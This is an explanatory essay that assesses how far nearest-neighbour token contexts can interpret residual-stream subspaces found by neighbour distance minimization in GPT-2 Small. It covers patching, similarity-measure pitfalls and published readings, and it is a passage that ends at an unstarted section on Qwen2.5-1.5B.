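# How reliable nearest-neighbour contexts are as an account of a residual-stream subspace, and how to test them

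## Residual-stream subspaces and how token contexts are recovered for them

A transformer language model such as GPT-2 processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a long vector of numbers for each token. Each layer changes that vector a little, and the last layer turns it into a prediction of the next token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, want to know what these vectors encode. One common method is to take part of the vector, search a large body of text for tokens at which that part has nearly the same value, read the passages around those tokens, and name what the passages have in common. If the word "under" comes just before the token in every passage, the part presumably encodes the previous word.

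It is harder to establish whether such a reading also explains what that part of the vector does in the model, and that question is the main subject here. The central case is *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025). Huang and Hahn split the internal vectors of three fairly small models (GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B) into parts without human labels, then read passages to say what individual parts encode.

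### The residual stream and its subspaces

The residual stream is the vector that the model keeps for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum of the token's embedding (the vector the model looks up for that token at the start) and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer consists of several heads, each of which copies information from one token's stream to another's. The MLP sublayer, a small feed-forward network, works on one token at a time. Both take a linear projection of the stream as input and add their output back to it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

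Because all this reading and writing is linear, the stream's coordinate axes have no special status. If we rotated the stream and every matrix that interacts with it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore no particular reason to expect any single coordinate to represent something, though a set of directions might. A linear subspace is all the vectors you can make by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. For example, a plane through the origin is a two-dimensional subspace of three-dimensional space. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, while a single attention head often works in only 64 or 128, so Elhage and colleagues point out that different heads can write to subspaces that do not overlap.

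Some evidence suggests that models use this freedom. *Talking Heads* describes two language models in which earlier layers write features into low-rank subspaces that later layers read, including a three-dimensional subspace in GPT-2. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trains small transformers on artificial sequences and correctly predicts in advance how many multi-dimensional subspaces the models will use and how many dimensions the subspaces will take up. It adds that finding such subspaces without supervision would need new tools.

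Cutting the stream into subspaces takes an orthogonal matrix, meaning a square matrix $R$ with $R^\top R = I$. Multiplying by it rotates the space, and possibly mirrors it, and leaves all lengths and angles as they were. After the rotation one just groups the coordinates into blocks:

$$\hat h = Rh = \begin{bmatrix}\hat h^{(1)}\\ \vdots\\ \hat h^{(S)}\end{bmatrix},\qquad \hat h^{(s)}\in\mathbb{R}^{d_s},\qquad \sum_{s} d_s = d$$

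Here $h$ is the residual-stream vector at some token, $d$ is its dimension, and each block $\hat h^{(s)}$ is a subspace activation. The split loses no information, since $R^\top \hat h = h$. The hard part is choosing $R$ and the block sizes.

### Neighbour distance minimization

Huang and Hahn start from a guess about why a model would keep different things in different subspaces. A model can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular, which is called superposition. This works badly for features that often occur together, but well for mutually exclusive ones. For example, the previous token cannot be both "the" and "under", so the directions for those two features never interfere. Mutually exclusive features should therefore be packed into one subspace, with separate groups of features in perpendicular subspaces. Each subspace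 should then behave like a variable in a program, holding one value at a time.

If that is right, the correct cut has a geometric signature. Suppose three mutually exclusive features lie in the horizontal plane of a three-dimensional space and two more lie along the vertical axis, and every activation is the sum of one feature from each group. Within the horizontal plane the activations fall on three lines, and each has a close neighbour. Now cut the space wrongly, into a vertical plane and the remaining horizontal axis. The activations scatter over the whole vertical plane, and the gaps between them grow. Neighbour distance minimization (NDM) looks for the rotation that makes the gaps small:

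$$\text{over all } R \text{ with } R^\top R = I,\ \text{minimize}\quad \frac1N\sum_{n}\sum_{s}\ \min_{m\neq n}\ \bigl\|\hat h^{(s)}_n-\hat h^{(s)}_m\bigr\|$$

$N$ is the number of activations, the double bars denote distance, and the inner minimum selects the activation $m$, other than $n$, that is closest to $n$ within subspace $s$. The objective favours a rotation of the stream that puts activations as close as possible to their nearest neighbours within each subspace. An activation can have a different nearest neighbour in each subspace. For language models, Huang and Hahn use Euclidean distance and, in the best setting, search about 410,000 activations for each neighbour. The objective does not use the model's later layers or its predictions.

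They also offer a second justification, which does not need the story about feature groups. The total correlation of the blocks measures how much they depend on one another:

$$\text{total correlation}=\Bigl[H(\hat h^{(1)})+\dots+H(\hat h^{(S)})\Bigr]-H(\hat h)$$

$H$ is entropy, roughly how spread out a variable is. A rotation leaves the last term unchanged, and small neighbour distances correspond to low entropy, so reducing the distances should reduce the first term and make the blocks more independent. Huang and Hahn call this interpretation heuristic. The standard entropy estimate uses the logarithm of the distance, but they left the logarithm out because it did not help in training.

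The objective doesn't determine the number or size of the blocks, so NDM sets them using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one block reduces uncertainty about another. Training on GPT-2 Small starts with 24 blocks of 32 dimensions. At regular intervals, NDM estimates the mutual information between every pair of blocks and divides it by the pair's combined dimension. It merges pairs that stay above a threshold, a few at a time, and then searches for neighbours in the merged block. Training stops when no pair exceeds the threshold. For the residual stream after GPT-2 Small's layer 4 (the fifth, since numbering starts at 0), the best run ended with 11 subspaces of 32 to 128 dimensions.

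Huang and Hahn tested NDM on toy models whose feature groups they knew in advance. It came close to the true groups in all four experiments and got the number and sizes of the subspaces exactly right in two. In the other two, which had 160 and 400 features, training sometimes got stuck in a local minimum and left a few subspaces with a mixture of groups.

For a real model, there is no known correct answer to check against, and two of the method's assumptions could easily fail. The method builds blocks only by merging 32-dimensional units, so a variable with only a few values, such as sentiment, would probably share its block with something else. It also assumes that one set of perpendicular subspaces fits every input. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) instead models activation space as many local regions, each with its own few directions of variation.

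### Two tasks and the idea of patching

Much of the evidence on GPT-2 Small comes from two tasks for which earlier work had already identified a circuit, a small set of model components that does most of the computation.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small gets this right 79.7% of the time. The IOI circuit has 26 attention heads. Some of them, at the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before and where. Others pass this information to the last token of the prompt, where a final set of heads avoids the repeated name and copies the other one.

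The Greater-than task comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). Its prompts look like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a valid continuation. Hanna and colleagues scored the model by the probability it gives to valid end years minus the probability it gives to invalid ones. GPT-2 Small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts. In the circuit for this task, attention heads in layers 5 to 9 bring the start year to the last token, and the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 raise the probability of later years.

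The evidence for both circuits comes from patching, the usual way to find out whether an activation matters to an output. One runs the model on an ordinary input and records the output, then runs it on a counterfactual input, a copy with a single property changed (1701 in place of 1732, say), and saves the activation of interest. One then reruns the ordinary input with the saved activation in place of the model's own. The change in the output is the patching effect. If the probability of years above 32 drops, the activation carried information about the start year that later layers use. Whole-state patching replaces the entire residual-stream vector at that place, while subspace patching replaces only one block $\hat h^{(s)}$. Patching therefore gives evidence about an activation's function, which is what later parts of the model do with it, whereas passages with similar activations give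 evidence about its encoded information, which is what one can tell about the input from it.

Huang and Hahn also used the two circuits to choose which layers to study, and took activations after layers 4, 6, 8 and 9. They chose the first three because, at certain tokens after each of these layers, the IOI circuit has finished writing a known piece of information but has not yet begun to use it. They chose layer 9 because the Greater-than circuit has by then finished moving the start year to the last token of the prompt, although the MLPs of layers 8 and 9 have already begun to use it.

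### The preimage of an activation

The idea of interpreting an activation by the inputs that produce it comes from Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*. Suppose an activation encodes only that the subject of the sentence is John. Then "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog" should produce the same activation, and a sentence about Mary should produce a different one. The set of inputs that a later layer could not tell apart by this activation shows what the activation encodes. Exact matches hardly ever occur in a real network, so the definition allows some slack:

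$$B_{z^q,f,\epsilon}=\{x\in\mathcal X:\ \exists\, t\ \text{ with }\ D(f(x)_t,\,z^q)\le\epsilon\}$$

The set $B$ is the preimage of the query activation $z^q$, which is the activation to interpret. $\mathcal X$ is the set of valid inputs, $f(x)_t$ is the activation at the same site in the model for token $t$ of input $x$, $D$ is a distance, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold that the researcher picks.

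A threshold is better than taking the ten or twenty nearest inputs because every activation has nearest neighbours, including one that carries no information. Huang and colleagues trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers and looked at the activation at the plus sign in 982+347. The eight closest inputs they sampled all had a first number beginning with 98, which suggests that the activation encodes the first two digits. But 013, 180 and 888 were only a little further away. No two activations at that site were more than 0.0184 apart, and the working threshold was 0.1, so the preimage was the whole input space. Replacing the activation with its average hardly changed the model's output (the KL divergence, the usual measure of how far two probability distributions differ, was less than one millionth).

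The choice of threshold affects the interpretation. For one attention head and the sum 550+737, a tight threshold admitted only inputs whose first number began with 5 and whose second began with 7. A looser threshold also admitted inputs with those two digits swapped, and at a still looser one the inputs shared only a 5 in one of the hundreds places. Huang and colleagues argue that these interpretations differ in how much detail they keep but do not contradict each other. That seems right for the cases they show, but it leaves the level of detail to the researcher, who by their account looks at the geometry first and then sets the threshold that best summarizes it.

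Huang and Hahn apply the definition to one subspace at a time. They replace $f(x)_t$ with the block $\hat h^{(s)}$ at token $t$ and set $D$ to one minus the cosine similarity, so an input belongs to the preimage if its subspace activation points in nearly the same direction as the query activation. Cosine similarity ignores length, so this search misses anything that a subspace encodes in the length of its activations.

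They give two reasons for preferring subspaces to the whole stream. If one block encodes the current token and another its position, few inputs will match the query on both, so few will count as close in the joint space. A block with large activations can also dominate the similarity score, so that the passages reflect only that block, even where some attention head depends on a block with smaller activations.

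### Retrieving the contexts

The original InversionView trains a second network, a decoder, to generate inputs in the preimage, then checks each one in the model under study. Huang and Hahn replaced the decoder with a search through stored activations, which they applied to GPT-2 Small.

1. Gather the text: 2,000 random sequences from MiniPile, a general text corpus, plus 1,000 IOI prompts and 1,000 Greater-than prompts.
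2. Run the model on all of it and store the residual-stream vector at every token after layers 4, 6, 8 and 9. This yields 1,178,970 activations per layer. Keep a record of which token, in which text, each one came from.
3. Multiply every activation by that layer's $R$, cut the result into blocks, and put the blocks of each subspace into a search index of their own, using the vector-search library FAISS. Layer 4, with its 11 subspaces, gets 11 indexes.
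4. Pick a query activation and retrieve the activations in the same index whose cosine similarity to it exceeds a threshold, usually 0.85.
5. Print the text around each retrieved token, read the passages, and name what they share.

The passages returned by step 4 are the recovered contexts. They are only a sample of the preimage, because the search can't return an input that isn't in the stored texts, whereas a decoder could in principle produce an odd input that breaks the pattern. Where too few passages cleared the threshold of 0.85, Huang and Hahn lowered it, in some cases to 0.7.

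Step 5 is the least mechanical. An activation may depend on a word hundreds of tokens back, and the common element can be hard to spot in so much text. To help, Huang and Hahn computed attribution scores, which estimate how much each earlier token contributed to the similarity with the query. They advise caution because the scores tend to concentrate on the most recent token.

Huang and Hahn trained NDM under 24 combinations of settings and kept the partition that scored best on subspace-patching tests drawn from the IOI and Greater-than tasks. All the GPT-2 contexts they publish come from that partition. Patching results therefore helped select the subspaces, though not the passages or the names, so any agreement between contexts and patching in GPT-2 Small is somewhat less independent than it appears.

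Their best-known illustration takes a single token, the "a" in a passage with the words "under a different licence", and reads it in four subspaces after layer 4. In one subspace the recovered contexts all have "a" as the current token. In another they have different current tokens, but "under" comes just before. The contexts in the third have little in common except that the token stands at around position 118 in its text, and those in the fourth are about licences and permission. The same subspaces give matching kinds of answers for the tokens on either side:

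| Subspace (dimensions) | Query token "under" | Query token "a" | Query token "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (96) | current token "under" | current token "a" | current token "different" |
| 6 (64) | previous two tokens, "copyrighted" and "work" (threshold 0.7) | previous token "under" | previous token "a" |
| 7 (32) | position around 117 | position around 118 | position around 119 |
| 8 (32) | software licences and permission | licences and permission | software development |

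The rows for current token and position depend little on the reader's judgement, because anyone can check a passage against them. Subspace 6 is less clear-cut, since for "under" it seems to hold two earlier words, and a passage with only one of them matches weakly. The topic row depends most on the reader. "Under" and "different" are two tokens apart in the same sentence, yet their contexts got the labels "software licences and permission" and "software development", and a second reader might well have given both the same label.

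## What shared contexts prove and what they leave open

Take the token "a" from the licence passage again, in the subspace where all its neighbours follow the word "under". Someone who concludes that GPT-2 Small uses this subspace to keep track of the previous token has made a longer argument than it seems. It has five premises:

1. The subspace is a real unit of the model, and not one arbitrary cut among many.
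2. The recovered contexts are a fair sample of the preimage.
3. The similarity measure separates two activations if, and only if, later layers can tell them apart.
4. The activation encodes the property that the contexts share, and not something that happens to go with it.
5. Later layers use that property.

Weaker claims need fewer of these premises. The weakest is that the subspace encodes, at this particular "a", that "under" came just before. This can be true even if the subspace is not a unit of the model, since any set of directions carries some information, and even if no later computation uses that information. A stronger claim is that the subspace encodes the previous token on every input. The choice of subspace starts to matter here, because an arbitrary one would probably encode a different mixture of things from one input to the next. The strongest claim is about the subspace's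 function, and it needs all five premises. The label "previous-token subspace" could stand for any of the three claims, so it is easy to confuse them.

How well a reading of one activation generalises to the whole subspace depends partly on how many activations are checked. Huang and Hahn illustrate the previous-token subspace with four adjacent tokens from one sentence. Even if they had drawn four tokens at random and the reading had been right each time, it could still fail on up to 53% of tokens, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit below 5% would take 59 successes in a row. They also looked at examples they did not print, and report that a subspace holds the same type of information "most of the time", but this is a judgement rather than a measured rate.

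### The subspace as a unit of the model

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn that researchers tend to assume a model is organized at whatever level their method gave good results. They recommend treating the choice of unit, such as a neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis. In one of their examples, researchers studying the prefrontal cortex excluded the neurons that were individually selective and could still decode task variables from the remaining population, which a neuron-by-neuron search would have missed.

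The best evidence that subspaces are real units comes from *Transformers learn factored representations*. The training data came from five hidden processes running side by side. Each of the 432 combinations of their outputs had its own symbol, so nothing in the sequences marked the processes as separate. A model that tracked all five jointly would need 242 dimensions, while one that gave each process its own subspace would need only 10. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance. The subspaces were close to perpendicular but not perfectly so, since their separate dimensions added up to 14 and together they took up 12.

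A harder version of the experiment replaced some symbols with random ones. This links the processes, so tracking them separately loses information that would help prediction. The models still came to use roughly 10 dimensions early in training. They continued to do so when there was little noise, but slowly began using more dimensions when there was more.

It is hard to say what this means for GPT-2. Training seems to push transformers towards separate subspaces even when this has disadvantages, but the variables behind ordinary text are rarely independent, and GPT-2 may have trained for long enough to move away from a clean separation. The models in the main experiments had four layers and read eight symbols at a time, and the paper only calls it plausible that larger models do the same.

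Even if GPT-2 Small does have such subspaces, NDM may not have found them. Across the 24 settings Huang and Hahn tried, the number of subspaces after layer 4 ranged from 5 to 14. The two best settings scored the same to two decimal places, yet one divided the stream after layer 6 into 11 blocks and the other into 15. Perhaps the finer partition subdivides the coarser one, so both could be right at different levels of detail. One could check this by testing whether a query token gets the same contexts under both. Hu and colleagues mention a comparable result for sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many single directions. The individual directions can change between training runs while the subspaces they occupy stay reproducible.

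### Neighbours that training has pulled together

NDM optimises its rotation to make neighbours close, and it would return some partition for any set of activations, even one with no groups in it. Close neighbours in a subspace are therefore not independent evidence that the partition reflects real groups. When there are groups to find, the objective does favour the correct partition. In a toy model with known groups, the average distance to the nearest of about a thousand activations fell from 0.011 to 0.004 as the blocks went from mixed to pure.

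The objective uses only vectors and doesn't require neighbouring tokens to share a previous word, so if they do, that is real evidence that the block tracks something in the text. The evidence is weaker for some readings, because a random rotation would roughly preserve relative distances. Neighbours in a random block would therefore probably resemble neighbours in the whole stream, which, as Huang and Hahn note, may simply have the same recent tokens. This makes it unsurprising when neighbours in a block share their current token. It is stronger evidence when the current tokens differ and only the "under" before them is the same, because a random block would be unlikely to produce that.

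A reader may also find a common thread in almost any ten passages. Researchers met the same problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from activations. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a comparison by Voita and Titov in which probes reached 97.5% accuracy on a real task and 91.9% on a control task at the same layer. The difference became obvious only when Voita and Titov measured how many bits it took to describe the labels given the activations, which was 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the control.

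A similar control would be easy to run for contexts. A researcher could apply a random rotation to the stream, split it into blocks of the same sizes, and mix the resulting sets of contexts with those from NDM. People would then name the property each set shares without knowing which method produced it. Huang and Hahn used random rotations as a baseline for patching effects and for the mutual information between subspaces, but not for contexts.

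### The contexts as a sample of the preimage

The search compares every stored activation with the query directly, so each passage it returns belongs to the preimage, but it may miss other passages that also belong. Huang and colleagues could check that their decoder did not systematically skip part of the preimage in an addition task, where the whole input space was 810,000 sums. With ordinary text, the pool of stored passages is a tiny part of what the model could read.

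A narrow pool can also hide information. When Huang and colleagues applied InversionView to the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, one head in layer 5 seemed to encode almost nothing, although earlier patching had shown that it mattered. They suggest that the head may detect the IOI pattern (two names, one of them repeated). Their decoder had seen only IOI prompts and so generated mostly inputs with that pattern. Comparing those inputs could not have shown whether the head detects it.

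The opposite mistake is to name a property that most of the pool has anyway. If 90% of stored passages were in formal English, ten passages picked at random would all be formal about 35% of the time. A reader who sees only the nearest passages can't tell how common the property is in the rest of the pool. It helps to look at passages just outside the threshold as well, which Huang and colleagues did routinely.

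### What the similarity measure can hide

Suppose a subspace has two dimensions, and every activation in it has the form $(10a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are each $+1$ or $-1$. Suppose also that later layers read only the second coordinate, so that $b$ affects the output and $a$ does not. Take $(10, 1)$ as the query activation and compare it with $(10, -1)$, which differs only in $b$:

$$\cos=\frac{10\cdot 10+1\cdot(-1)}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{101}}=\frac{99}{101}\approx 0.98$$

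With a threshold of 0.85, the search returns every input that has $a=+1$, whatever its $b$. The reader sees that the inputs share $a$ and that $b$ varies freely. They would be right to conclude that the activation encodes $a$, but wrong to conclude that it doesn't encode $b$ or that the subspace matters in the model because of $a$. With a threshold of 0.99, the search returns only inputs with both $a=+1$ and $b=+1$. These contexts reveal $b$ as well, but they don't show that $b$ matters and $a$ does not.

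There is nothing special about the number 10. If the activations are $(ka, b)$, two that differ only in $b$ have a cosine of $(k^2-1)/(k^2+1)$, so a threshold $\tau$ hides $b$ whenever $k$ is larger than $\sqrt{(1+\tau)/(1-\tau)}$:

| Cosine threshold | $b$ disappears once $a$ is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.85 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 14.1 |

Huang and Hahn sometimes lowered the threshold to 0.7 to get more passages, which makes it easier to overlook something. Raising it to 0.99 brought out finer differences in their position subspace.

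Differences in scale of this size are common in real models. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to five dimensions often dominate cosine similarity in the later layers of GPT-2 and three other transformers. This dominance was largely absent in the earliest layers. After they removed the three most dominant of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's last layer, the recomputed similarities explained only 23% of the variance in the original ones. The dimensions that dominated similarity were not the ones that changed the model's predictions most when individually set to zero.

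*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) reports that 2 of 768 directions hold 90% of the residual-stream variance after GPT-2's block 3. Keeping only the 8 highest-variance directions preserved about 95% of the variance but raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 directions preserved 99.9% of the variance, but perplexity was still 145. The low-variance directions therefore matter, though the experiment doesn't show that the high-variance ones are unimportant. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) reports that interventions on low-variance directions also disrupted the output in much larger models, although these directions contribute little directly to the next token.

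Splitting the stream into subspaces partly solves this problem. After layer 9, two of Huang and Hahn's subspaces, each with 32 dimensions, hold about 40% of the variance, while the one with the largest patching effect in the Greater-than task holds less than 4%. A search in the whole stream would hardly reflect differences in that subspace, but a search within it does. The same imbalance can still occur inside a subspace, as in the example.

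#### Information carried by length

Cosine similarity ignores length, so two activations that point the same way have a cosine of exactly 1, and no threshold can separate them. The best argument for ignoring length is that GPT-2 rescales the stream to a standard length before each sublayer uses it. Guda also found that behaviour depended on the direction of activations, not their magnitude, across 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters.

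However, the rescaling applies to the whole vector, so it preserves the length of a single block relative to the rest. If a block has length 3 and the rest of the stream has length 4, the whole vector has length 5, and rescaling it to length 1 leaves the block with length 0.6. If the block's length doubles to 6, the whole vector has length 7.2, and the block's length after rescaling is 0.83. Later layers then receive a different input, even though the cosine between the original block and the doubled one is still 1.

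This may have happened in a subspace that Huang and Hahn could not interpret. After layer 4, almost all activations in one 32-dimensional subspace point in a similar direction, so a cosine search returns nearly everything. In the examples shown, the activations' lengths mostly vary between 10 and 50, but reach about 2,000 at the end-of-sequence token. A subspace after layer 8 shows the same pattern, yet it has the largest patching effect of any subspace in one of the IOI tests, so it must carry something the model uses. It is unclear whether that lies in the lengths or in small differences of angle, but a search with a cosine threshold of 0.85 would miss it either way.

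#### Giving every dimension the same weight

Euclidean distance reflects length, but switching to it is of limited help. Huang and colleagues tried both measures on the IOI circuit and got the same interpretations after raising the threshold for relative Euclidean distance from 0.1 to 0.4. This agreement is largely to be expected, because the relative Euclidean distance between two vectors of equal length is $\sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$, so a cosine distance of 0.1 corresponds to a Euclidean one of about 0.45.

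Both measures also give every dimension the same weight. Huang and colleagues list this as a limitation of InversionView, since the geometry of the activations may differ between directions, and leave alternatives to future work. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardizing, which means subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its spread. In the example, this turns $(10a, b)$ into $(a, b)$, so activations that differ only in $b$ have a cosine of 0. The cosine now reflects differences in $b$, but it still gives the irrelevant $a$ just as much weight.

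To get rid of $a$ as well, the distance has to reflect what a later component reads:

$$D_W(z,z')=\lVert W(z-z')\rVert$$

$W$ is the matrix through which that component reads the subspace. In the example, it picks out the second coordinate, so the distance becomes $|b-b'|$ and the recovered contexts share only $b$. One can't choose $W$ by looking at activations, because it depends on the later layers. The premise about similarity therefore already assumes something about function. For attention heads, one can take $W$ from the model's weights, and Huang and Hahn propose tracing connections between subspaces this way. But GPT-2 Small has 84 heads and seven MLPs after layer 4, and each may read the same subspace differently.

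Equal weights are a defensible default. Salfati added a little noise along one direction at a time and found that, averaged over tokens, predictions were about equally sensitive to all 768 directions. This average could still hide an attention head that reads a few directions on a few tokens, and such heads are often what researchers want to understand.

### The shared property and its correlates

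Even if the contexts are representative and the measure is right, the passages share more than one property. Those found in the topic subspace are about licences and permission, but they probably also contain legal vocabulary, formal sentences and the word "licence" somewhere in the last hundred tokens. These properties tend to occur together in ordinary text, so we can't tell from the contexts which of them the activation depends on.

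If two properties coincided in every possible input, it wouldn't matter which one we named, because anyone who could infer one from the activation could infer the other. It matters when an input has one property without the other, such as a chatty message about a fishing licence or a contract about something else. If we have named the wrong property, our prediction for that input will be wrong.

The argument is strongest when the contexts differ in everything except the proposed shared feature. For "a" in the previous-token subspace, the passages have different topics, positions and current tokens, so it is difficult to think of an explanation other than "under". Other explanations are much harder to rule out for the topic subspace, because passages on similar topics also use many similar words.

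### Encoded information and function

Huang and Hahn describe the method in terms of encoded information, which later components can use but may not. Unused information is fairly likely in the residual stream, because additions stay there unless a later layer cancels them. Information about the previous token, for example, may remain long after the last head that used it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, makes the same point about probes, which can pick up "leftover" information from earlier processing.

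Neuroscience has long distinguished between information that can be decoded from brain activity and information that predicts behaviour. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorized it. For language models, *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* describes amnesic probing, in which Elazar and colleagues deleted a property from the activations and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. As a control, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions. How well a probe could detect a property was not correlated with how important that property was for the task.

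Language models often miscount the letters in a word, but *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that probes could recover the correct count from most layers with over 80% accuracy. At earlier layers, they could do so even when the model then gave a wrong answer. Someone who read contexts at those layers might well conclude that the model will use the correct count in its answer. The result shows that one can't infer the output from what an earlier layer encodes. It doesn't prove that later layers ignore the count, since they may read it before something else overrides it.

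For some properties, being present in a subspace is better evidence of use than for others. The embedding puts the current token in the stream from the start, so finding it in a subspace is weak evidence that the model uses it. The previous token gets there only if an attention head copies it from the neighbouring stream. Training adjusts heads according to their effect on predictions, so a head would be unlikely to learn this copying if the copied token were never useful. The copied token has therefore probably been useful to some later component on some inputs, but this doesn't show which component, or whether it reads this subspace at this layer.

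An intervention can settle whether the model depends on the subspace activation. But Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance (changing it affects the behaviour) from its causal role (the operation it performs), and several accounts of the role may fit the same effect. Choosing between them requires predicting beforehand where the effect should appear and what should stay the same. If a subspace supplies the previous token to later heads, then replacing "under" with another word in that subspace alone should change where those heads attend and leave what the model encodes about position and topic largely unchanged.

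## What researchers have found by reading contexts

Huang and Hahn read contexts for every subspace that NDM found in GPT-2 Small after layers 4 and 9. They arrived at a description for nine of the 11 subspaces after layer 4 and nine of the 13 after layer 9:

| What the contexts share | After layer 4 | After layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Local context (the most recent tokens) | 5 subspaces, 512 dimensions | 5 subspaces, 416 dimensions |
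| Previous token | 1 subspace, 64 dimensions | none |
| Repetition | 1 subspace, 64 dimensions | none |
| Induction output | none | 1 subspace, 64 dimensions |
| Syntactic role | none | 1 subspace, 64 dimensions |
| Position | 1 subspace, 32 dimensions | 1 subspace, 32 dimensions |
| Topic | 1 subspace, 32 dimensions | 1 subspace, 64 dimensions |
| No clear conclusion | 2 subspaces, 64 dimensions | 4 subspaces, 128 dimensions |

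After layer 4, local context usually means the last one or two tokens. After layer 9, it is often a longer span, such as a clause. In induction, a common mechanism in language models, an attention head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Syntactic role includes whether a token is the subject or begins a clause, though the categories need not match a linguist's.

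The four unexplained subspaces after layer 9 make up 17% of the dimensions but about 43% of the variance, so counting subspaces probably makes the description look more complete than it is. The 43% doesn't measure how much of what the layer does remains unexplained, though, because high variance doesn't imply importance.

The local-context subspaces are difficult to tell apart. For the token "John", the contexts in subspace 0 after layer 4 have some first name at that position and more than one name in the text, while those in subspace 1 have exactly "John". Subspace 2 mostly holds the exact current token. Huang and Hahn do not explain what distinguishes subspaces 3 and 5. NDM is meant to make its subspaces independent, but five subspaces that all depend on the same one or two tokens can't be very independent. The label "local context" may cover several variables that a reader can't easily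 separate, or NDM may have split one large variable into pieces.

### Readings that change with the input

Huang and Hahn call a subspace consistent if it holds the same type of information across inputs, and they apply the term generously. In the phrase "for a while", subspace 0 holds the current token at "for" and "a", but the whole phrase at "while". They count this as consistent because the phrase is common enough to act as a single unit.

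Subspace 4 after layer 4 is a bigger exception. In the contexts recovered for one occurrence of "water", the current tokens vary, but each has already occurred several times in its text. For "ac", which occurs only once in its text, the recovered contexts all have "ac" as their current token. Huang and Hahn conclude that the subspace encodes repetition when a relatively uncommon token is repeated, and the current token otherwise.

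They suggest that the block may hold the current token by default, and that the model overwrites it when it detects a repetition. They also consider that NDM may have split the space imperfectly, putting a repetition subspace and a current-token subspace into one block. The published contexts fit both explanations, but a higher threshold might separate them. If repetition overwrites the token, the nearest neighbours of a repeated "water" should still include other repeated words. If the block holds both the token and the repetition, only other repeated "water" tokens should remain.

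The split may be imperfect, since other subspaces already hold the current token and NDM is meant to avoid such duplication. But something similar happens after layer 6. One subspace there holds the token that induction has copied, but in many cases induction is not active and the contexts are more about the current token. Huang and Hahn say they deliberately picked their two published examples from cases where induction was active. We would expect to see this pattern more than once if the model often leaves the current token in a subspace that is otherwise unused, though NDM could also have split the space imperfectly both times.

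The rule for subspace 4 is hard to test as it stands. Huang and Hahn formed it after seeing the examples, and it doesn't specify how uncommon a token has to be. If a repeated token fails to show the repetition pattern, one can always say the token was too common. Choosing a frequency cut-off in advance would fix this.

### Too few neighbours, or too many

For some query activations, hardly any stored activations reached the usual similarity threshold of 0.85. Huang and Hahn lowered the threshold to 0.75 for the token "licence" in the current-token subspace, and to 0.7 for "under" in the previous-token subspace. Matches may be scarce because the pool of text is too small or because the activation encodes more than the label describes. Huang and Hahn suspect the second reason for "licence".

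One case after layer 9 gives better evidence on this. The query came from ordinary text, and the encoded information was approximately "79". The pool contained Greater-than prompts with the start year 79, but they came up only after Huang and Hahn lowered the threshold to 0.7. Since these prompts had the named property but missed the original threshold, the activation must encode something else as well.

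The same subspace also shows how the choice of text affects the label. It has the largest patching effect in the Greater-than task, and a reader who saw only Greater-than prompts could reasonably call it the start-year subspace. In ordinary text it also holds "10", the word piece "ant" and, in one case, what seems to be a mixture of "activities" and "performance". Huang and Hahn therefore describe it as an induction-output subspace, with the start year as one use.

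Subspace 9 after layer 4 has the opposite problem. As the previous section described, a cosine search in this subspace returns nearly everything because the activations differ mainly in length. Huang and Hahn found that the length is almost always small in the middle of a word that spans several tokens, but they did not settle on an interpretation. Subspace 10 shows the same pattern less often.

The researchers suggest some subspaces are hard to interpret because NDM may need more training, the model's variables may not be perpendicular, or a variable may be too abstract to recognize from inputs. Patching a similar subspace after layer 8 affects the IOI task, and they suggest this subspace carries a signal not to attend to a certain part of the text. If so, reading more passages might not help much, because the passages would share only what the model does next.

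### Information from far back in the text

A reader of recovered contexts usually sees the most recent part of each passage and a few tokens after it. That is enough to identify the previous token, but not to tell whether a word is repeated or what the passage is about. In the "water" case, Huang and Hahn had to search the full text to confirm that the word had occurred before.

Their attribution scores should make this easier. They scale a passage's initial activations to a tenth, two tenths and so on up to full strength, and run the model on each version. They then average the gradient of the similarity to the query and multiply it by the initial activations, which gives each token a score. They hold the attention weights fixed during these runs, so a token's score reflects the information that a head copied from it, but not its effect on where the head attends. If induction copies "B"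 in the sequence "A B … A", the method highlights only "B", although "B" was copied because the two "A"s match.

In practice the scores helped little. They tended to favour the latest token, and they were so small that Huang and Hahn multiplied them by 20 for the repetition examples. Interpretations that depend on distant text are therefore less secure than those that depend on the current or previous token.

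### Two subspaces in Qwen2.5-1.5B

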